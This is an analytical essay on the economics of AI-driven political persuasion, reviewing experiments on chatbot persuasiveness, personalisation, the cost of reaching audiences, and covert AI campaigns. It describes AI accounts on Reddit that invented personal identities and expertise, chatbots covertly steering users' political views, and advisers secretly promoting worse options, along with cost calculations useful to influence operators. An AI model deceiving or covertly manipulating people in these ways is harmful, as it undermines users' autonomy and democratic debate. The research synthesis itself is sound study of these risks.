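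Automated writing helps a person working alone the most, mainly by saving time. At 15 posts an hour, one person would need about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work, to write 65,000 posts. Reviewing machine-written drafts instead would take about seven months. An unattended system could write all the posts for about $93, or run on a computer the person already owns. One person with some technical skill could therefore manage the writing for a campaign of this size, but copying the Brexit network would also require 13,000 accounts.

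## Whether AI replaces persuasive skill and knowledge of the audience

Cheap text helps an operation only if it persuades somebody. The Internet Research Agency had to find writers who could argue convincingly, then teach them about the Americans they were arguing with. Models can now replace persuasive skill, at least in text conversations. It is less clear how far they replace knowledge of the audience, partly because that phrase covers several things.

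### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of skill. Researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

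The researchers made the human side as strong as they could. They ran a tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers (people who do paid tasks online) competed to persuade strangers, then invited back roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in every group except the randomly chosen crowd workers could win up to £1,000.

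| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual crowd worker or debater beat the models either. The best, a debater with extra coaching, reached an estimated 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9 in the same two experiments. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

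In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a model or to one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Giving away part of a small windfall is easier than changing a vote, but it does at least cost participants money.

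Most of the change in attitudes wore off. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, and 2,782 rerated the proposals. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The researchers had published plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up. If the decay is typical, a conversation in the last week of an election campaign has several times as much effect by election day as one the previous winter.

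Persuasive skill used to be expensive. A 14-minute conversation with a canvasser on £140 an hour costs about £33. At the wages Musser estimated for Russian operators, the same conversation costs between 33 cents and $2.22. The models in these experiments wrote about 294 words per reply, so six replies come to roughly 2,400 tokens, or 12 cents at the price of GPT-6 Astra. If the Russian staff argued as well as an average British crowd worker, their wages would come to between $7 and $47 for each person persuaded. The model would cost under a dollar per person persuaded, or about $6 counting only the 1.9 points that lasted. These sums leave out the cost of the model's prompts and, more importantly, the difficulty of getting a stranger to talk for 14 minutes.

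### Why the models won

Practice with the models did not make people much more persuasive. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could argue with the model, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims but were 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

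Limiting the models' speed and message length had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore told some models to write about 51 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The models' lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points without these limits and 0.0 with them (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

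The models' advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a throttled one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

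Volume is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, but that was an increase of only about 1.6, which left them below five per conversation. They still tied with a throttled model that made twelve, so people may persuade more with each claim than models do. The test also changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered.

The format put the human persuaders at a disadvantage that real propagandists would not have. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, to stop anyone using AI text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A troll farm can keep a file of prepared arguments. An expert human might also do as well as a model in a comment thread, where nobody is waiting for the answer and a short post has no room for 37 claims. But few operations can hire experts, and even when throttled,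 the models were about twice as persuasive as ordinary crowd workers.

### Advertisements and articles

A campaign can also persuade people without a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video in an experiment with 12,988 people in August 2025. The issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. On a 100-point scale, support rose by 20.3 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by 13.5 points among people who watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case.

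All four models in the experiment were more persuasive than the video, ranging from Grok 4 at 18.8 points to Claude Sonnet 4 at 22.4. The chatbots were also more persuasive in arguing against a higher minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9. That comparison is weaker because the video failed to play and the researchers had to take the human figure from their earlier study, adjusting it for differences between the samples. In that study, an older model had been no more persuasive than people.

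The chatbots had more time to persuade. They typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes more than two minutes to read, and participants also had to type replies. The experiment shows that one chat persuades more people than one short video, but video may well persuade more people per minute.

The results also complicate the explanation based on volume. Half of the chatbots had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, the approach that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used to change attitudes. On average, the instructions made no difference. They helped three of the models slightly but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Anyone running an influence operation would have to test the instructions on the model they planned to use.

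Most influence operations publish posts and articles, where the evidence of superhuman skill is weaker. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) found that 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read an article from a real covert campaign and 43.5% of those who read one by GPT-3. The articles raised agreement by 23.0 and 19.1 points respectively, so GPT-3's text was 83% as persuasive, or *m* = 0.83 in the formula *m*/(1 − *s*). An operation that switched to GPT-3 would have gained overall if writing took more than 17% of its budget. GPT-3 is far weaker than any current model, so the break-even share is probably lower now, or zero.

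### What a small model can do

The developers of the largest models could control who used this skill if no smaller model had it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how much size matters, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect.

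Other changes mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training by OpenAI differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Several techniques with a better reputation, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

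Llama-3.1-8B is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-4o took roughly fifty times as much computing to train, so the trend predicts that Llama will be about 2.7 points less persuasive. The researchers added a second model to choose Llama's replies. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the second model predicted would change their mind most. With this help, Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

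Training the judge, however, took 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how far each participant's opinion moved. The conversations averaged about nine minutes, so paying participants £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, would cost about £100,000 for that many. The judge was also a version of GPT-4o, and an operator who builds a judge on a hosted model depends on the model's developer. An operator could try to train one from an open-weight model, but the study did not test this.

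Records of what changed people's minds may be scarcer than computing power. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because someone could train persuasive models on transcripts labelled with their results.

An operator without a judge can still achieve much of the persuasive effect of commercial models. Two Llama models, the small one and one with 405 billion parameters, averaged 7.3 points without any training for persuasion, about three-quarters of the commercial models' 9.8. If the small model alone scored somewhat lower, it would still be in the range of the human groups in the table, although the two sets of experiments used different issues and participants.

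The settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet telling the large Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy still saves the expense of checking a model's claims.

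### Language and culture

Knowledge of an audience begins with its language. Any current model can write idiomatic American English, and the Russian agency's staff could have used one to learn about "purple states". This help with language and local knowledge is probably the largest saving AI offers a foreign operation, but experiments have tested it less than any other.

Nearly all the evidence concerns British and American participants reading English, the language in which models have the most training text. None of these experiments had a foreign propagandist run a campaign with a model's help and then measured whether local readers noticed anything odd. The experiment with GPT-3 articles comes closest, because the articles compared well with real covert propaganda, but readers were asked whether they agreed with the claim, not whether the author seemed local.

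A model can also write fluently but poorly understand what people think. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes an earlier evaluation of nine models across 22 American demographic groups. None of the models reproduced the groups' spread of political opinions, even when asked to answer as a member of the group. Newer models may do better, but a model that treats all young Catholics or all rural Democrats as alike will write messages that sound stereotyped to many of them.

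### Data about individuals

Tailoring a message to one person requires facts about that person, which a model does not have unless someone supplies them. In the experiments, participants supplied these facts by filling in a questionnaire. Real targets won't do that, so an operation has to buy records, steal them or guess from what people post in public.

Language models make it cheap to guess someone's age or politics from their posts. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, reading fifty posts of 100 tokens each costs about a twentieth of a cent, less than a researcher earns in a second. The price is the same whether or not the guess is right.

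Personalising a message with wrong information about the reader can make it less persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor some messages to false details about the reader, such as the wrong age or party. These messages moved opinion by 3.1 points, about half as much as generic messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of charity appeals, also found that falsely personalised messages raised less than generic ones in both of its experiments. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two.

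### Fitting the message to the person

Even with accurate data, studies disagree about whether a tailored message persuades more. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the results most favourable to tailoring. Matz and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals for different personalities and moral outlooks, then showed them to 1,788 people in all. Extraverts, for example, preferred iPhone advertisements written for extraverts. Of 33 such effects the researchers tested, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction.

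Most of those tests compared a matching message with one written for somebody else. A preference for the matching message may show only that the other one put people off, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. In their last study, they compared personalised advertisements with generic ones among 297 people whose personalities they already knew. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers there was no significant difference.

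These experiments also measured how persuasive people found a message or how much they said they would pay, not whether it changed their minds about a political question. When each participant saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement or political speech, the matching version still got higher ratings but did not significantly change what people would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports gains from matching real political advertisements to personality, but those gains were also in ratings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their donations.

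A result from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) has made personalisation look more powerful than the evidence allows. In the study, 900 participants took part in ten-minute online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person who didn't have it.

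That comparison both replaces a person with a model and adds personal data. GPT-4 without the data had odds 21.9% higher than the human debaters, a difference that could be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so adding the data raised the model's odds by about 49%. The original paper called this gain statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reports that it was not. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%, so the study is compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or with none. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still presents 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and does not mention that this persuader was human.

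The debate results also fit the volume explanation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. Under that limit, and without personal data, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person.

Experiments that measure political attitudes and compare the same model with and without personal data find much less benefit from personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each of several thousand Americans, of the kinds campaigns can find in voter databases. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2, though the difference was not statistically significant. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. On sanctions against China, tailored messages did clearly worse, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for generic ones.

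Teeny and Matz, two of the psychologists behind the favourable results, objected that simple demographics are a poorer basis for tailoring than personality. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain this information. They agreed that richer data or a better model might produce a gain. Personality data might well work better, but an operation would first have to infer each target's personality and would get some wrong.

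In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to people or conversing with them. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools should teach. GPT-4 wrote a single generic message, wrote one adapted to the participant, argued with the participant over six turns, or asked questions meant to lead participants to persuade themselves. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the self-persuasion version was often the weakest.

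The finding on conversation conflicts with that of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who found that talking to GPT-4o added 2.9 points to the 6.1-point effect of reading a 200-word message from it. The conversations in the American experiments lasted a few minutes at most, which may explain the difference.

The findings on tailoring conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences much smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points. *The levers of political persuasion* had a far larger sample, which allowed it to detect a gain of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. It tested several methods, including giving the model each participant's own explanation of their views and training the judge on personal data, and none added more than a point.

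Personalisation's gain of 0.43 points on a base of 8.5 is about 5%, so it lowers the cost per persuaded person only if it adds less than that to the cost of an exposure. For an exposure that costs five cents, the limit is a quarter of a cent per person. Having a cheap model read people's public posts might cost less than that, but buying data from a broker might not.

The figure may be low partly because a chatbot adapts to what a person types, even without a file on them. Someone who types that they are worried about hospital waiting times, for example, gives the model a topic to address. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies conflict because they use personal data in very different ways, from a participant's age to their starting opinion.

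Knowledge of the audience also helps in deciding whom to approach. These experiments do not measure that benefit, because the researchers assigned messages at random to people who had agreed to take part. The Russian agency's tweets went mostly to people who already supported its candidate. Yet for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Finding people who disagree could therefore increase persuasion by far more than the 5% gained from tailoring messages.

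### Covert replies on Reddit

Only one of these experiments tried tailored AI persuasion on people who did not know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite challenges to their opinions. After the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, the lack of consent caused an outcry. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was withdrawn from circulation. The moderators released the comments with Reddit's permission, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 of them.

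The Zurich team's system worked much like the judge in the Llama experiment. For each post, a model wrote 16 replies, another model ranked them, and the software posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. Some replies were generic. For others, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned a "delta", the mark users award when a comment changes their view. The forum supplied this kind of training data free, while collecting it in a survey would cost about £100,000.

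The typical reply was 226 words. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, 75% cited outside sources and 93% disagreed with the user on some point, though 73% conceded something. The account referred to an identity such as the user's age, religion or politics in 46% of the replies, and claimed an identity of its own in 43%. Some accounts claimed professional expertise or past trauma. One, arguing against giving educated people more political power, mentioned a job in tech and described construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts.

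Survey experiments have barely tested tailoring in which the model adapts the speaker's supposed identity as well as the argument. The Internet Research Agency's staff maintained its false identities by hand, but the Zurich system could invent a person with relevant firsthand experience for each thread.

The archive does not show how well this worked. Reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. The 33 accounts averaged 46 comments each, so if these totals are typical, between 13% and 26% of comments would have earned a delta. But people come to this forum to hear opposing arguments, and there is no matching figure for human replies in the same threads. A delta also records a user's public statement that their mind changed, not a measured change in attitude.

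The archive cannot settle the question of tailoring either, because it does not label which comments were personalised or which model wrote them. Jaidka and Ahmed used another model, Llama 3.3, to classify the comments, and checked some of its classifications by hand. They compared the results with earlier studies of human comments from the same forum, but not from the same threads. Forum members also raised the possibility, still unresolved, that some of the users the accounts argued with were bots too.

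## The cost of getting people to listen

Apart from the Zurich team on Reddit, the researchers who measured AI persuasion tested it on people who had agreed to take part. A propagandist has to reach listeners some other way, and Chen and colleagues tried to find out what that costs.

They began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supports lower tuition for immigrants without legal status. Others discussed the policy by text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, which made no difference. The second experiment added two issues and used a newer model and campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot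 again did no better than the advertisements.

Newer models are more persuasive than such videos. But the two methods tied here, so any difference in their cost per persuaded person must come from the price of an exposure or from how much of each effect remains outside a survey.

### Three ways to find listeners

Chen and colleagues first spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Fifty-five people sent it at least one message, so each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising. Running the model added about five cents per conversation. If the conversations had the same lasting effect of 5 points as in the survey, the cost per persuaded person would be $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

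A second advertisement offered people $1 to take part. Chen and colleagues spent $96.35 on advertising and $168 on gift cards for 102 conversations. Including computing, this came to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded person. However, 29 of the participants wrote only one message. Counting only the 73 who wrote at least two raises the cost per persuaded person to $73, which eliminates the apparent gain from paying people to take part.

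The third source was Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. A conversation there cost about $2.39, or $48 per persuaded person. All three figures are below the $100 that Chen and colleagues calculated for video advertising. (The version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*)

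The Meta figures combine the price of recruiting people on Meta with the 5-point effect from the Prolific experiment. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone they recruited on Meta changed their mind. When they compared transcripts, the people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta.

### One guess decides the ranking

Chatbots come out cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of the video to 1% of its survey value and did not cut the effect of the chatbot at all. Let *r* be the share of the video's effect that survives outside a survey. One showing costs $0.05 and has a lasting effect of 0.05 × *r*, so the cost per persuaded person in dollars is

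0.05 ÷ (0.05 × *r*) = 1/*r*

This reproduces the $100 for the lowest expert guess (1%) and the $7 for the median (14%). The highest guess (60%) gives $1.67. The video is cheaper than the unpaid Meta conversations if more than 1.4% of its effect survives, and cheaper than all three chatbot methods if more than 2.1% does. The table adds a recalculation for the 14% case that is not in the paper.

| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded person |
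|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement, 1% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video advertisement, 14% survives (recalculated) | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid participants from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues also chose a cautious price for the advertisement. They used about $50 per thousand showings, which campaign professionals said they had paid in the 2024 election, rather than Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the video would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded person even if only 1% of its effect survived.

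There were reasons to choose the lowest guess. Field experiments on real campaigns often find effects close to zero, and experts tend to overrate how persuasive messages are. A figure of $7 per person persuaded also looks too low for a whole election. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, reports that American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 cycle. At $7 each, that would have persuaded 266 million people, roughly the country's adult population. Opposing advertisements cancel out and some only ask for donations, but $7 is probably closer to what a campaign pays to persuade the easiest people than to what it pays on average.

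Leaving the chatbot's effect uncut is harder to justify. The cut should be smaller than the video's, because someone who types replies is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But if only 14% of the chatbot's effect also survived, the three chatbot methods would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded person. The chatbot remains more expensive even with better models. In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved opinion on the tuition question about 1.5 times as much as a video did. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, a conversation bought on Meta would cost $49 per persuaded person, still seven times the recalculated price of the video.

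### What the software saves

The Meta trial allows a direct test of the third premise, that the costs AI removes were the ones holding operations back. An unpaid conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 was spent on advertising to get people's attention and five cents on the model. The share of the budget spent on producing the conversation, *s*, is therefore 1.4%, and a free model would let an operator hold only 1.4% more conversations for the same money.

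Whether labour or recruitment was the main expense before AI depends on whom the model replaces. At the wages Russian operators paid, a 14-minute conversation cost between $0.33 and $2.22 in labour. Recruitment added $3.63, so it was already the larger cost, and the total came to between $3.96 and $5.85. Replacing the worker with a model lowers that total to $3.68, a saving of between 7% and 37%. A British professional canvasser costs about $33 for the same 14 minutes, so the total falls from about $36 to $3.68. The third premise is therefore false for a troll farm but true for anyone who had to hire skilled persuaders at a rich country's wages.

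The premise is weaker for posts and advertisements, because a single text can reach any number of readers. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that how many people see a message matters more than how much it persuades each of them. Reach does vary more than persuasiveness. In the British experiments, the best models were about three times as persuasive as randomly chosen crowd workers, while the Russian agency's output ranged from tweets that nobody shared to a page that reached 1.4 million people in a week.

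### Running out of listeners

Even a cheap method is limited by the number of people it can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters and cost roughly $263,000. The operator would then have to find more people elsewhere.

Meta has a far larger audience, but few people respond. Of 8,253 users who saw the paid invitation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Showing it to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would cost about $4 million at the trial's prices. Chen and colleagues calculate that this would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. They think even these numbers may be too high, because a university placed the advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the 130 million would be as willing to chat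 as the users in the trial.

By comparison, YouTube estimated that a month of video advertising would reach 42 million people. If 1% of the survey effect survives, that month would gain 21,000 supporters for about $2.1 million. On that assumption, the video gains 50 supporters for every 100,000 people who see it, only slightly more than the 44 the chatbot gains for every 100,000 who see the invitation. These figures give little support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that conventional advertising is much easier to scale. Video has a large advantage only at the median guess of 14%, when the same month of advertising would gain 294,000 supporters.

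### Listeners who come by themselves

All these calculations assume that the operator has to buy attention. The Zurich accounts bought none, because they joined threads where users had asked for opposing arguments. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas for changing someone's view. That rate of about 8% is lower than the 13% to 26% suggested by the reported totals for individual accounts. Generating 16 candidate replies of 226 words for each comment would cost about 24 cents even at the price of GPT-6 Astra, so each delta would cost about $3 in generated text. But few places online have users who ask for opposing arguments, and 1,783 comments over four months is a tiny number for a campaign that needs to sway an electorate.

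The more serious possibility is that people will bring their questions to a chatbot themselves, because whoever controls the chatbot then doesn't have to pay to reach them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested that possibility in a field experiment. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

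- The first group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.
- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of around 0.09 standard deviations, so the covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies,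 because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

Their result fits the idea that persuasion is limited mainly by exposure. People mostly want help with other things, so a chatbot that waits for users to raise one economic policy may rarely discuss it. An average of 1 point could mean that covert argument hardly works, or that it works as well as open argument but only on the one user in twenty who raises the subject. For an operator with one chatbot and one policy, both explanations lead to the same small overall effect. The difference matters a great deal for other designs, such as an assistant that brings up politics unprompted, or one that slants its answers on dozens of related subjects.

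The experiment also did not test the kinds of decisions people actually ask for advice about. Hidden steering can work well on those. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option. Those advisers multiplied the odds that a person preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight, and at least three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful. But every participant discussed the choice the adviser was trying to influence, and few people have firm views about fitness trackers. An unfamiliar ballot measure may be closer to that situation than a well-known economic policy is.

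A small average effect can still add up to a large total when exposure is free. One percentage point of 121 million users would be about 1.2 million people, twenty times what Chen and colleagues expected from showing their invitation to half of America's adults. No single company has all those users, they do not all vote in one country, and the true effect may be zero. But any gain would go to the company that runs a popular assistant, or to a government that can compel that company. A troll farm would first have to persuade millions of people to adopt its own chatbot.

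### Phone calls and text messages

AI can also reduce delivery costs directly, because some of them are wages. A telephone canvasser spends most of a shift dialing numbers that nobody answers. Suppose a caller paid $15 an hour dials 30 numbers an hour, and one call in twenty leads to a conversation. Each conversation then costs $10 in wages before it begins. With software that dials for two cents a call, reaching the same person would cost 40 cents. These prices are invented for illustration, but the saving does not depend on the exact numbers.

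Fraudsters have the same incentive. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, point out that the need for human callers used to limit telephone scams, and that synthetic voices and language models now reduce that need. However, a scam can pay for itself if one call in thousands empties a bank account, while a political operation gains only one supporter from a successful call.

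AI can already make political phone calls. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, reports on a *PNAS* study led by the political scientist Ethan Busby. In May and June 2025, about 4,300 American adults held live telephone conversations with an AI caller, half about spending on national defence and half about aid to the poor. The researchers varied whether the caller sounded male or female, but this made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was. Women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid.

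That study provides little evidence about what it costs to get people to listen, because the participants came from a survey company and had filled in a questionnaire before the call. It did not test how many strangers would answer the phone, or stay on the line after learning that the call was about the defence budget.

Text messages offer some evidence from real campaigns. Companies now sell bots that can text thousands of voters at once in a candidate's style, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some people in the industry told NPR that the bots would transform campaigning. Others said that political texts are annoying and limited, and that AI will not improve them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one 2026 midterm campaign in which 1.7% of the voters targeted by a chatbot replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed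 engaged for an hour or more.

A low reply rate is no obstacle if messages are cheap enough, though Tadepalli takes these rates as a sign of weakness. If a text costs three cents to send, a reply costs about $1.76, less than any of Chen and colleagues' conversations. Adding five cents for computing and assuming a lasting effect of 5 percentage points brings the cost to $36 per persuaded person. But some replies will be just one rude word. If only the people who stayed for an hour count, a conversation costs $9 to $18, and the cost per persuaded person rises to between $180 and $350. On the campaign's figures, then, AI texting could be either cheaper than Chen and colleagues' chatbots or several times more expensive, depending on what a typical reply looked like.

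Low prices may not last, either. If every campaign and every fraudster can dial for two cents, people will answer fewer calls from numbers they don't know. If the share who talk fell from one in twenty to one in two hundred, the software in the example would cost $4 per conversation instead of 40 cents, and a human caller would cost $100. Cheap calling could hurt honest campaigns that rely on volunteers more than it hurts the operators whose calls made people stop answering.

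### Public dislike of AI outreach

People say they dislike machines that canvass them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read a description of outreach from a campaign that took a different position on that issue. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

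On seven-point scales, participants rated AI outreach as less acceptable than human outreach, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, by 0.38 and 0.50. But the difference in their willingness to take part was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.02 points in one country and −0.03 in the other. Willingness was low for both, averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness could not fall much further, because few people want to hear from the other side about an issue they care about.

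Participants judged a description rather than a real call or chat, so their answers may not predict how they would react to one. People seem less bothered by AI in practice. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not it was identified as AI. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that participants were more open to opposing arguments when researchers attributed them to an AI, which participants saw as more objective. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's British sample, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of a chatbot.

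Losing trust harms a political party, and the price per conversation doesn't include that harm. The participants knew that a machine was contacting them and that a campaign had sent it. A covert operator hides both facts, so an influence operation mostly avoids the loss of trust. If people discover the machine but not its owner, they may blame the group the operator was impersonating.

### Do laboratory effects carry over?

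Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult. Some of the researchers who found large effects agree. David Rand, who worked on experiments with voters in several countries, says chatbots can persuade only if people engage with them, which AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes as a high bar. Rand still expects chatbots to become more important in campaigns.

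Tadepalli argues that the large effects measured in studies do not translate into persuasion in the real world. Participants volunteer their time, read long and dense messages, and tend to trust the AI, conditions Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion". Outside a study, the same text has to compete for attention with everything else on a person's screen.

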